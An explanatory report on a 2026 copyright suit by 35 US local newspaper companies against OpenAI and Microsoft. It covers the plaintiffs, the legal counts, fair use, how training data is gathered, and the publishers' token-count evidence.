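# The suit by nearly 400 US local newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training

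## What was filed, by whom, and the terms needed to follow it

On 24 June 2026, 35 newspaper companies ("the publishers") sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan, in the Southern District of New York. Together the publishers run nearly 400 local newspapers and news sites in 33 US states. They allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied hundreds of thousands of their articles without permission or payment and used them to build OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft is a longtime investor in OpenAI and its computing partner. The case is Richner Communications, Inc. et al. v. Microsoft Corp. et al., No. 26-cv-5320. Richner, the first plaintiff listed, is a Long Island publisher with about 150 employees.

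Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), which opened the case, is 55 pages long and includes a request for a jury trial. A complaint sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, which have not yet been proved. Many sentences in this one begin with "upon information and belief", which lawyers use for things their clients believe but do not know first-hand. The publishers use it, for example, when they allege that Microsoft took part in every step of OpenAI's training work, and for much of what they allege about how OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices.

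Platkin LLP, a law firm in Belleville, New Jersey, represents all 35 publishers. *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft* (Wildstein, 2026) reports that Matthew Platkin, until recently the attorney general of New Jersey, founded the firm earlier in 2026. The article also calls the suit the largest coordinated legal effort so far by local and regional papers over the use of their reporting in AI.

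The defendants are Microsoft and ten OpenAI entities. The publishers have named OpenAI's whole corporate chain, from the nonprofit foundation at the top to the companies that sell ChatGPT subscriptions. The list may count one organisation twice, because the publishers say OpenAI, Inc. became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 but name both as defendants.

The publishers say they can sue in Manhattan because both companies have offices in New York and several of the newspapers operate in the district. They add that OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the same court in earlier cases, including the one the New York Times brought in 2023. Judge Sidney Stein is already overseeing a large group of copyright suits against OpenAI there. On 29 June, a federal judge asked the publishers why their case should not wait for rulings in that group, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026).

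### The publishers

The largest employer among the plaintiffs is Ogden Newspapers of Wheeling, West Virginia, which one family has owned since 1890. Ogden has about 1,400 employees, papers in 17 states and a print circulation of around 300,000. CherryRoad Media has about 102 outlets across 19 states but only about 300 employees. Rye Media Partners, which publishes the Rye Record in the suburbs north of New York City, has three employees. The Mountain Home News in Idaho has six employees and about 1,170 print readers.

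The staff figures in the complaint add up to roughly 4,200 people, about a third of them at Ogden. (This assumes that the 602 employees listed for WEHCO Newspapers, an Arkansas group, include the staff of its subsidiary, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.) The circulation figures are harder to add because some publishers give paid circulation and others give a total. Community Impact, a Texas chain with about 165 employees, reports a circulation of 2 million, several times Ogden's.

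The papers include the Daily Hampshire Gazette in Massachusetts, which traces its history to 1786, and the New York Amsterdam News, which has covered the city's Black community since 1909. The Riverdale Press in the Bronx and the Odessa American in Texas have won Pulitzer Prizes.

The 35 plaintiff companies are not all separately owned. Newspapers of New England is the parent of three other plaintiffs, and WEHCO is the parent of one. Three more have AIM Media in their names, and another three have Rust Publishing.

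### The papers reported as joining in July

A week after the filing, some newspapers appeared to be joining the case. On 1 July the Valley News, which covers towns along the New Hampshire-Vermont border, published David Brooks's *Valley News joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft* (2026), which reported that the paper's owner "has joined in a civil suit" against the two companies. The Concord Monitor published its own version the same day, Brooks's *Monitor joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft in AI training* (2026), and the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript published Brooks's story on 6 July.

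The suit covered the Concord Monitor, the Valley News and the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript from the first day. Their owner, Newspapers of New England, was an original plaintiff, and so was its subsidiary Newspapers of New Hampshire. Paragraph 82 of the complaint lists the three papers as the subsidiary's publications. The papers were telling their readers about a suit their owner had already brought, and Brooks's own reports quote from the document of 24 June. The publishers would ordinarily add a plaintiff by filing an amended complaint, and they do not appear to have filed one.

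A headline in Financial News, a South Korean business daily, may have added to the impression that the suit has grown. *More Than 400 U.S. Local Newspapers Join Joint Legal Action* (2026) appeared on 2 July, but the article gives the original count of 35 publishers in 33 states. Other newspaper groups have since filed separate suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, lists those by USA Today and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi.

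### The three counts

A count is a single legal claim within a lawsuit. The publishers bring three, and who sues whom differs from one to the next.

| Count | Claim | Brought by | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Copyright infringement (17 U.S.C. § 501) | Five publishers | Microsoft and all the OpenAI entities |
| II | Vicarious copyright infringement | The same five | Microsoft and seven OpenAI entities |
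| III | Removal of copyright management information (17 U.S.C. § 1202) | All 35 publishers | The OpenAI entities only |

Five publishers bring the first two counts: the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Concord Publishing House, H.S. Gere and Sons, The New Mexican, and Newspapers of New Hampshire. They sue over works they have registered with the US Copyright Office, so they are called the five registered publishers below.

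Count I covers what the defendants are supposed to have done themselves: copying the articles into training collections, running those collections through the models, and giving users answers that contain the articles' text. Count II concerns responsibility for somebody else's infringement. A company is vicariously liable if it had the power to stop another party from infringing and profited from the infringement. The publishers argue that Microsoft fits this description because it ran the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and then built the models into its own products. They make a similar argument about OpenAI's parent companies and the subsidiaries below them. (The heading of this count names an "OpenAI Global PBC", which is not on the list of defendants. The publishers presumably mean OpenAI Group PBC.)

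Count III rests on a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA. Some press reports blur this distinction, including The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright*, which describes the suit as "three counts of copyright infringement" but later mentions the DMCA. Wildstein's report separates the two kinds of claim.

Count III is the only claim that 30 of the 35 publishers bring. If it fails, those 30, including Ogden, CherryRoad and the Rye Record, would have no claims left as the case stands. Count III does not name Microsoft, so they have no claim against Microsoft, even though it is the first defendant listed.

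### What the law protects in a news story

Copyright in a news story covers its wording but not the facts it reports. If a local paper reports that the town council has voted five to two to close the library, anyone may repeat that fact, including a rival paper or a chatbot, without asking the paper or paying it. Copying the reporter's sentences, however, requires either permission or a legal excuse.

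This rule is harder to apply when a computer does the reading. A program cannot learn the facts in an article without first copying the article, including its sentences. OpenAI can therefore describe training as learning facts that belong to everybody, while the publishers can describe the same step as wholesale copying of protected text. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, and the dispute is over which one should matter legally.

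A story is protected by copyright from the moment a reporter writes it down. But the owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and registration costs money. Only "certain Publishers", in the complaint's words, pay for it. A claim under section 1202 of the DMCA does not require registration, which is how the other 30 publishers can take part in the case.

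Section 1202 protects "copyright management information", the details attached to a work that identify it and its owner. On a news site these are typically the headline, the byline, the name of the paper, the copyright notice and the link to the terms of use. The publishers cite as an example a Long Island Herald article, "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons", which has its own title and byline and appears on a page with the site's copyright notice and terms. Removing such details violates the section only if the person removing them does so knowingly, and knows or has reason to know that the removal will help to bring about or hide an infringement.

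Fair use, which comes up in nearly every suit of this kind, is the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent, such as quoting a book in a review. Courts judge it case by case on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Because fair use is a defence to infringement, it bears directly on the first two counts and less directly on the third.

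### How a language model uses text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from examples to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Fortune (2024) described such models as analysing enormous volumes of digital text, including news articles, until they become good at writing their own.

The developer first gathers text from web pages, books and other sources, and stores it. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take several. In English, 100 tokens typically come to about 75 words. The publishers use tokens to measure how much of their writing they found in public collections of training text.

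During training, the model is given a stretch of text, say "the school board voted to approve the", and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, perhaps "budget", and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token a little more likely next time. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion. After an enormous number of these parameter adjustments, the model can write fluently about school boards in general. Developers usually then train the model further on selected text or human feedback to shape how it answers, which is called fine-tuning.

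A trained model retains articles only through their effect on its parameters, not as stored files. For most articles this effect is probably slight, but models can sometimes reproduce long passages of training text nearly word for word, which researchers call memorization. The publishers argue that a model able to do this contains a copy of the article in the legal sense.

Retrieval, unlike training, happens when a user asks a question. If the question is about last night's council meeting, ChatGPT cannot answer from its training, which ended months earlier. Instead, the system searches the web, fetches pages that look relevant and passes their text to the model along with the question. The model uses that text to write its answer, and its parameters do not change. Retrieval can therefore reach an article published this morning, and a paper's reporting could appear in a chatbot's answer even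 if it was never in a training collection. The publishers object to both training and retrieval, and say that retrieval makes a new copy each time a user's question leads the system to one of their pages.

### What the companies have said

The Next Web reported that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft responded to requests for comment when the publishers filed suit, and that OpenAI has long argued that training on public text is fair use. OpenAI makes the same argument in its dispute with the New York Times. "Our models are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use," the company wrote in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, where it also argues that facts and knowledge belong to everyone. Publicly available text can still be protected by copyright, as almost everything on a newspaper's website is. Microsoft appears to have made no public statement about the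 suit.

The publishers rely on OpenAI's statement, made years earlier, that nobody could train the leading AI models of the day "without using copyrighted materials", which they treat as an admission that the copying was deliberate. In the opening pages of the complaint, they attribute the words to testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave before the British House of Lords, and both Wildstein and The Next Web repeated that. In a footnote some 35 pages later, the publishers instead cite written evidence that OpenAI submitted to a Lords committee in December 2023.

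## Why small local papers sued, and why they sued together

Few of the publishers have explained in their own words why they sued. Two executives did so in July to Brier Dudley, who edits the Free Press Initiative, a Seattle Times project on the problems of the newspaper business. *Local newspapers' AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (Dudley, 2026) quotes the two executives, Zack Richner of Richner Communications and Jeremy Gulban, who runs CherryRoad Media, as well as the publishers' lawyer, Matthew Platkin. The column argues in favor of the suit, and the Seattle Times filed its own suit against OpenAI and Microsoft two months later.

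Other plaintiffs have said less about why they sued. Brooks, who covered the suit for the Valley News, quoted the complaint but nobody from the company that owns the paper. Ogden, the Santa Fe New Mexican, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette and the N'West Iowa Review appear to have published no explanation of their own. Most of the evidence about the publishers' motives therefore comes from Dudley's interviews and from documents that Platkin's firm wrote.

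### What the publishers want

The most obvious motive is payment for articles that OpenAI and Microsoft have allegedly already used. Richner told Dudley that AI tools were "built on the backs of our workers" and had created trillion-dollar companies, while the papers received none of the proceeds. Richner said the publishers want those proceeds "shared fairly" but did not name a figure.

Insider NJ's *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), which reproduces the law firm's press release, refers to "millions" of stolen articles, but the same lawyers allege hundreds of thousands in the complaint. The lower figure is safer to use because lawyers answer to the court for what they put in a complaint.

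Gulban, by contrast, talked mostly about the future. Newspapers spent billions of dollars building websites that could earn money from advertising and subscriptions, and Gulban expects AI companies to collect that money instead, "even though they're not creating" the content. Gulban began buying newspapers in 2020 and so missed the industry's early years online. Older colleagues say papers back then "gave away the content and hoped for the best". This time, Gulban said, publishers want to be "more in control of our own destiny".

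Payment for past copying would not give the newspapers that control, so they would also need a court order limiting what the companies may do with their articles, or a licence with terms they can enforce.

The strongest warnings about the papers' survival are in the lawyers' documents. In *Richner Communications, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026), the publishers write that the AI boom will be "a death knell for local journalism" unless the court holds the companies accountable. Neither Richner nor Gulban went that far in Dudley's column. Local papers were in trouble long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because search engines and social media had already taken much of their advertising. That older decline will make any harm from chatbots harder to measure.

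The publishers also write that OpenAI and Microsoft guard their own code and models with licences, paywalls and legal threats, and should have to respect other people's work in the same way. Platkin presents the suit as a demand that AI companies innovate "fairly and within the bounds of the law", and Richner told Dudley that AI tools may help journalists do their jobs. The publishers would probably accept chatbots that use their reporting if the companies paid for it and agreed to conditions.

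Platkin is also concerned about who gets a say, and told Dudley that the small papers are "not at the table". The Polish technology site CentrumXP reported that Platkin thought it would be unfair if the eventual solution benefited only the biggest companies in the market, and not the people doing reporting that few newsrooms still do.

### How thin the margins are

By Dudley's count, roughly 5,400 papers produce most of the country's local journalism, so the coalition includes about 7% of them. The newspaper business has been shrinking for two decades. Northwestern University's 2025 *State of Local News* report counted 213 US counties with no local news source and 136 newspapers that had closed in the previous year.

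The publishers say in the complaint that they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and licensing their content. They allege that OpenAI and Microsoft have damaged advertising and subscription income by drawing readers away from the papers' websites, and licensing income by taking articles without paying. In describing themselves, the publishers give staff numbers and circulation but not revenue or profit, so an outsider can judge their finances only indirectly.

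Platkin calls the plaintiffs "largely mom-and-pop operations". That is true of many. Of the 34 that give a staff figure, 14 have 30 employees or fewer, and together those 14 employ about 245 people. The description doesn't fit WEHCO well, with about 600 employees, or Ogden, with 1,400, although Ogden is still family-owned. CherryRoad is one of the larger plaintiffs, but its 300 or so employees average only about three for each of its 102 outlets.

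WEHCO's figures show why these companies worry about web traffic. It has about 67,600 paid subscribers and more than 2.3 million monthly online users, or one subscriber for every 34 users. Many of those users presumably click on a story or two and leave. Their visits bring in a little advertising money, which WEHCO loses if a chatbot answers their question first. The publishers' company profiles give no evidence of how often that happens. They do show that Community Impact, the Texas chain, has shrunk slightly, from 40 outlets during the period the suit covers to 37 now, but the publishers do not say that AI caused the drop.

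### The deals small papers did not get

OpenAI began paying some news organisations for their work in 2023. By the summer of 2024 it had licensing deals with the Associated Press, News Corp, The Atlantic, Axel Springer of Germany and Prisa of Spain, among others, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, reportedly stood to receive more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology.

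Some of these agreements gave publishers more than a fee for articles. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2024 that Dotdash Meredith, which owned People and Better Homes & Gardens, also got OpenAI tools to improve its ad targeting. The Associated Press may also have received technology through its deal. When the publishers suing OpenAI explain why they can sue in Manhattan, they describe that deal as OpenAI licensing its models to the news agency.

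Dudley writes that small papers "were left out". The simplest explanation is the cost of making a deal. One contract with News Corp covers several national newspapers and their archives. To license the Rye Record, which has three employees, OpenAI's lawyers would need to negotiate, draft and administer a contract for a tiny fraction of that material. Local papers did get deals when their owner was big enough. OpenAI's October 2024 agreement with Hearst covered more than 40 newspapers, many of them local or regional.

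Small publishers could in theory solve this problem by selling their work as a group, but even large companies have found that difficult. IAC, Dotdash Meredith's parent, tried to build a coalition of publishers to bargain over AI licences, but the effort collapsed because the members' business incentives conflicted, according to a CJR report citing Axios. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree on a minimum price may be breaking it, even if each is small.

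The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in Congress in 2018, would have let news publishers bargain jointly with the largest technology platforms, but it never passed. Dudley blames technology companies and their allies for the defeat of federal and state bills to help publishers get paid, and concludes that the courts are now the papers' best hope. Suing together over past copying carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a price, and a settlement could include terms for future use.

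No plaintiff appears to have said publicly that it asked OpenAI or Microsoft for a licence or was offered one. The New York Times, by contrast, negotiated with both companies for months before it sued in 2023. Alden Global Capital's newspapers sued in 2024 without trying to negotiate, according to a source in Axios's *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024). Platkin's remark about the table could mean that the companies turned small publishers away, or only that neither side approached the other. The difference may matter in court, because whether a working market for licences exists bears on fair use.

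### Sharing the cost

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its case since 2023, according to Dudley. A bill that size, split evenly among 35 publishers, would come to $800,000 each, or about $267,000 per employee at the Rye Record.

The publishers' own costs should be far lower, because the Times's lawyers have already done much of the groundwork. They can also share work that would be much the same for one paper as for 35. For example, one consultant employed by Platkin's firm searched public collections of training text to see whether they included the publishers' websites. A paper with six employees could hardly have commissioned that search, let alone disputed the results with OpenAI's engineers.

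Platkin LLP's press release includes no fee terms. Lawyers often take cases like this on contingency, collecting a share of what their clients recover and no fee if the clients lose. This would explain how the smallest plaintiffs could afford to take part, but it is not known whether the publishers have such an arrangement.

Earlier suits by regional papers had large owners behind them. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) describes a November 2025 suit by nine regional publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. MediaNews Group, an Alden company, owns or manages all nine. The publishers in the Richner case have no common owner to pay the bills or make decisions.

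The 35 plaintiffs are still easier to organise than 35 unrelated companies would be. Five of them, including Concord Publishing House and the three Rust companies, give Cape Girardeau, Missouri, as their principal place of business. If plaintiffs with the same parent, address or distinctive company name are counted together, there are about two dozen groups.

Suing together also helps the papers negotiate. If OpenAI settled with one weekly paper, it would remove one small claim and perhaps encourage hundreds of others. OpenAI and Microsoft might pay extra for a settlement that ended the claims of nearly 400 outlets at once.

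The publishers may not all want the same settlement, though. The 30 that have brought only the claim about removed bylines and copyright notices have more reason to accept an early offer than the five registered publishers, who are also suing for infringement. (One of the 30, Eagle Urban Media of Brooklyn, says in the complaint that it owns registered works too, so it might be able to add an infringement claim.) Platkin's firm represents both groups, and legal ethics rules bar it from accepting a joint settlement unless each client agrees in writing, knowing what the others will get.

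### Why this is not a class action

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class by finding, among other things, that the members' claims have enough in common and that the named plaintiffs will represent the rest fairly. When the suit is for money, the outcome generally binds every member who does not opt out. The judge must also approve any settlement, because most of the people it affects took no part in negotiating it.

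The Richner case has no such class. Each of the 35 publishers sues in its own name and must prove its own claim. They therefore avoid a fight over class certification, which can take years and which defendants often win. Each publisher can also decide for itself whether to settle. But each must do a plaintiff's work, such as handing over documents and answering questions under oath, which is a burden for a newsroom of three.

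The other 5,000 or so local papers would get no money from a win. Dudley hopes they would benefit indirectly, either from a ruling that narrows fair use or from a settlement that becomes a model for paying everyone else. Both are possible, but a trial judge's decision does not bind judges in other cases, and companies often keep settlement terms confidential.

Papers outside the coalition cannot safely wait for the outcome either, because a suit by named plaintiffs does not pause anyone else's deadline to sue. A class action generally does pause the deadline for the people it would cover.

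Several other publishers have brought their own suits. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* that the two papers sued on 4 September, taking the number of publisher cases against OpenAI past a dozen. Newsday is based on Long Island, where Richner publishes the Herald. D'Auria (2026), who covered the suit for Newsday itself in *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*, described alarm about chatbots among news organisations across the country.

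A month later, Emmerich Newspapers formed its own small coalition with the owner of the Ojai Valley News in California and four Coopwood publishing companies. They sued in Mississippi, where Emmerich is based. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they accused both companies of copyright infringement, and OpenAI alone of removing author credits and copyright notices. These claims are much like the Richner publishers'.

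### Cooperation, and doubts about suing

In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft put up as much as $10 million in cash and software credits, through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, for AI projects at a handful of metropolitan news organisations. The Seattle Times and Newsday were among the first five recipients, and less than two years later both were suing the two companies. The money was for trying out AI in their newsrooms, so it did not settle what the companies might owe for the papers' archives.

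Microsoft told Dudley that the claims in the Richner suit "lack merit" and resemble those in earlier cases, and that AI tools are "not a substitute" for the work of journalists and local news organisations. The publishers would agree with the last point, since Platkin argues that AI systems do not cover council meetings or investigate local crimes. But they worry about losing income, because chatbots may still take away readers whose visits help to pay reporters' salaries.

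OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded with the company's usual fair use argument, Financial News reported. If the courts accept that argument, OpenAI would owe the papers nothing for training.

Dudley, who supports the suit, writes that a win is no "silver bullet" and that the industry needs many other kinds of help. A one-off payment would do little for a paper that loses money every year, though an annual licence fee might help.

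Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and newsrooms, has a different reservation. In *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, published in September, Werdmuller (2026) admitted to "complicated feelings" about the newspaper suits and asked whether publishers give a fair deal to the people who create their value. The question applies to the Richner case too. Richner speaks of tools built on the backs of workers, but under US law an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write on the job, so any award would go to the publishers, who could spend it on reporters, debts or dividends.

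Freelancers, unlike staff, usually keep the copyright in their articles unless they have signed it away. The New York Amsterdam News has about 18 full-time employees and 46 regular freelancers, so whether it can claim for much of what it has printed may depend on what those freelancers signed.

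## How the papers' articles are said to have entered the training data

OpenAI has never published a list of the web pages it trained its models on, and the publishers sued without having seen that data. They rely on indirect evidence from two public collections of web text that resemble OpenAI's.

### From a website to a training set

One route is through Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages goes back to 2008. Its crawler, a program that follows links across the web, requests a page from the newspaper's server much as a reader's browser would. The server sends back the headline, byline and story, along with menus, advertisements and the copyright notice at the foot of the page. Common Crawl stores a copy, which anyone can download.

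An AI developer then downloads part of the archive and discards most of it. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 41 monthly batches of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019, about 45 terabytes of compressed text, according to its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It kept pages that resembled collections it considered high-quality and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original. A clearly written council story would probably be more likely to pass such a filter than a page of classified ads. If 20 newspapers ran the same wire story, most of the copies would presumably be removed as near-duplicates.

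The other documented route was through links on Reddit. To train GPT-2, OpenAI itself fetched pages that Reddit users had linked to and compiled them into a collection called WebText. Each link needed at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. WebText covers links up to December 2017, and its successor, WebText2, adds links from January to October 2018, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The publishers refer to 45 million links, but the finished WebText had about 8 million pages, according to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), a psycholinguistics paper that used GPT-2. WebText2 had 20.3 million.

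On either route, software has to separate the story from the rest of the page. OpenAI said it used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to do this for WebText, and the publishers' claim about missing bylines depends on what those programs leave out. The remaining text becomes tokens, about 800 for a 600-word story.

Newer articles may have gone directly from a paper's site to OpenAI. The company runs its own crawlers and says publishers can tell it whether those crawlers may use their sites for search results or for training. The publishers allege that the defendants crawled their sites directly, but their detailed evidence is about the two older routes.

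### What went into GPT-3

GPT-3 appears to be the last major model for which OpenAI published the make-up of the training data. The company trained it on 300 billion tokens from five collections.

| Collection | Contents | Share of training mix | Average number of passes | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
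| Books1 | Books from the internet | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | Books from the internet | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia | English-language articles | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) OpenAI deliberately drew more often on the collections it thought were better. The model went through WebText2 about three times on average, but through less than half of the Common Crawl text. An article in the Common Crawl portion could have been on OpenAI's servers without GPT-3 training on it, while an article from a popular Reddit link was much more likely to be used in training. The publishers object to the copying of articles into the collections as well as to the training, so this difference matters less to them.

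OpenAI has since deleted Books1 and Books2. ChatGPT Is Eating the World has followed a dispute over whether the company must reveal what its lawyers said about the deletion. The deletion should not affect the newspapers much, because both collections held books.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers write that OpenAI stopped disclosing meaningful information about its datasets when it released GPT-3. This is a little unfair, since they rely on the GPT-3 paper for their own list of datasets. But the paper gives only names, sizes and a short description of the filtering, with no list of web addresses that a newspaper could check. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues regretted that OpenAI had not made the data available to researchers.

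OpenAI disclosed much less about later models. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company said it was giving no details of how it built the dataset. In August 2025, it published a document about GPT-5's safety testing, which the publishers say contains little or nothing about the sources of the training data. The publishers allege only "on information and belief" that OpenAI has kept using Common Crawl and WebText, though the claim is plausible.

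Outside researchers have found indirect clues to the training data in OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by taking a large sample of text, merging the pair of characters that occurs most often into one unit, and repeating the process thousands of times. The order of the merges depends on what was in the sample, so researchers can use it to estimate the sample's makeup. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that English web text made up 84% of the sample behind GPT-2's tokenizer, 27% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o. Code made up much of the rest in the two later samples. However, a tokenizer's sample may differ from the text used to train the model, and the method cannot show whether a particular newspaper was in either.

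### The publishers' token counts

The consultant working for the publishers' lawyers searched OpenWebText and C4 for the publishers' websites. OpenWebText is an attempt by outsiders to recreate WebText, a dataset OpenAI never released. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered English-language version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google researchers created it, and the company used it to train its own models.

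The publishers list the results by company. The table below gives the largest figures, some odd ones, and the figures for all five registered publishers, which are the only ones suing for infringement.

| Publisher | Tokens in C4 | Tokens in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Ogden Newspapers | 71,039,148 | none listed |
| CherryRoad Media | 15,854,582 | 550,205 |
| AIM Media Midwest | 15,119,562 | 158,658 |
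| WEHCO Newspapers | 6,346,220 | 179,415 |
| Richner Communications | 2,963,190 | none listed |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire (registered) | 2,346,200 | 142,467 |
| Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (registered) | 2,096,772 | 138,144 |
| Concord Publishing House (registered) | 1,976,747 | none listed |
| H.S. Gere and Sons (registered) | 1,207,887 | 106,853 |
| New York Amsterdam News | 653,629 | 706,403 |
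| AIM Media Indiana | 1,487 | 891,256 |
| The New Mexican (registered) | 334 | 14,848 |
| All other publishers listed | 9,609,156 | 491,908 |
| **Total** | **129,214,914** | **3,380,157** |

Of the 35 publishers, 33 have a figure for C4 and 21 have one for OpenWebText. The two without a C4 figure are Casa Grande Valley Newspapers, which has one for OpenWebText, and Newspapers of New England, whose three subsidiaries have their own figures.

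The publishers give their C4 total as "more than 115 million" tokens, but their individual figures add up to about 129 million, and they do not explain the difference. Double counting could account for a small part of it. WEHCO owns the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, so WEHCO's 6.3 million tokens may include the newspaper's 2.1 million. No other parent company has a figure alongside its subsidiary's. Removing the overlap would reduce the totals to 127.1 million tokens in C4 and about 3.2 million in OpenWebText. An exhibit to the complaint breaks the C4 count down by web domain, which should let OpenAI's lawyers check for this overlap.

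Dodge and colleagues counted 156 billion tokens in C4, so the publishers' 129 million tokens make up about 0.08% of it. This share is approximate because the publishers do not say how their consultant counted, and two tokenizers can give different totals for the same text. C4 has 365 million pages, with an average of about 430 tokens each. At that length, the publishers' tokens would fill roughly 300,000 pages, which fits their allegation that the defendants copied hundreds of thousands of articles. The number would be lower if their stories run longer than the average web page.

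If the publishers had the same share of GPT-3's Common Crawl data, that data would have included about 340 million tokens of their text. The model would have trained on about 150 million of those, or one in every 2,000 tokens it processed. These figures are only a rough guide because OpenAI filtered Common Crawl differently.

Ogden has 55% of the papers' tokens in C4, and Ogden, CherryRoad and AIM Media Midwest together have 79%. The five registered publishers have about 7.6 million tokens, which is 6% of the papers' total and about one token in 20,000 of C4 as a whole. The other 94% comes from companies suing only over the removal of bylines and copyright notices, so the publishers' largest totals give little support to the infringement claims.

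### What the counts can prove

Neither collection is OpenAI's, though the publishers at one point imprecisely call C4 a snapshot of the Common Crawl dataset that OpenAI used. C4 and OpenAI's data are different selections from the same archive.

C4 is nevertheless good evidence that the articles were available to OpenAI in Common Crawl's archive. Google's researchers removed pages from the Common Crawl snapshot but did not add any, so every page in C4 was in the archive in April 2019. That month falls within the period from which OpenAI drew its 41 batches.

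C4 cannot show which pages survived OpenAI's filter. Google's researchers used fairly simple rules. They dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word on a list of obscene terms. Along with a stricter test for English, these rules cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. OpenAI selected pages by how closely they resembled high-quality text, so each filter must have kept some pages that the other removed.

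Even so, a filter is unlikely to have removed everything the publishers had written. If OpenAI had kept only one in 100 of their roughly 300,000 pages, it would still have had about 3,000, and it also drew on dozens of other monthly batches. GPT-3's training data very likely included articles from Ogden and the other large groups.

The evidence is much weaker for any one article, and an infringement claim has to identify particular works. The New Mexican, one of the five registered publishers, has only 334 tokens in C4, or perhaps 250 words. Its 14,848 tokens in OpenWebText are better evidence, enough for around 18 stories of 600 words.

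OpenWebText is an imperfect substitute because its builders reconstructed WebText later, when some pages may have changed or disappeared. But OpenAI's rule for choosing links was simple and public, so a page in OpenWebText had a good chance of being in WebText too.

The two counts also differ for individual publishers. AIM Media Indiana has nearly 900,000 tokens in OpenWebText and almost none in C4. Ogden has more than half the C4 total and no figure for OpenWebText. Reddit users may not share many Ogden stories, but the publishers don't explain either case. If a publisher's figure for one collection is a poor guide to its figure for the other, it may also be a poor guide to OpenAI's data.

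The consultant counted text by website, but newspapers' sites carry a good deal of material that the newspapers do not own, such as wire stories, syndicated columns and press releases. The publishers would have to subtract it to work out how much of their own work was in either collection.

The counts are also old, since C4 stops in April 2019 and OpenWebText dates from the same year. The publishers have no similar figures for anything they have published since, or for the data used to train any model after GPT-3.

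### Paywalled articles

The publishers allege that the defendants also copied articles from behind paywalls. The token counts can't show whether this happened, because what a crawler could collect depended on how each paywall worked. Some newspapers' servers send the full text only after a subscriber logs in, so a crawler gets the headline and perhaps a paragraph. Others send the whole article and use a script to hide it in the reader's browser. A crawler that does not run the script can collect the full story without logging in. Many papers also allow a few free articles a month, or add a paywall to stories that were once free.

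To prove the allegation, the publishers would need to find in OpenAI's data the full text of articles that only subscribers could read at the time. They would also need server logs or similar records to show who fetched the articles and how. The suit does not depend on proving this, since none of its three counts is a separate claim for getting around a paywall.

### The fight over searching OpenAI's own data

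The best evidence would come from searching the data OpenAI used. The New York Times and several other news organisations with older suits have been trying to search it since 2024. The group, which court papers call the News Plaintiffs, also includes the New York Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis.

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of laptops in one room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could run their own searches. In a motion filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of work there. They also say OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says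 that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again.

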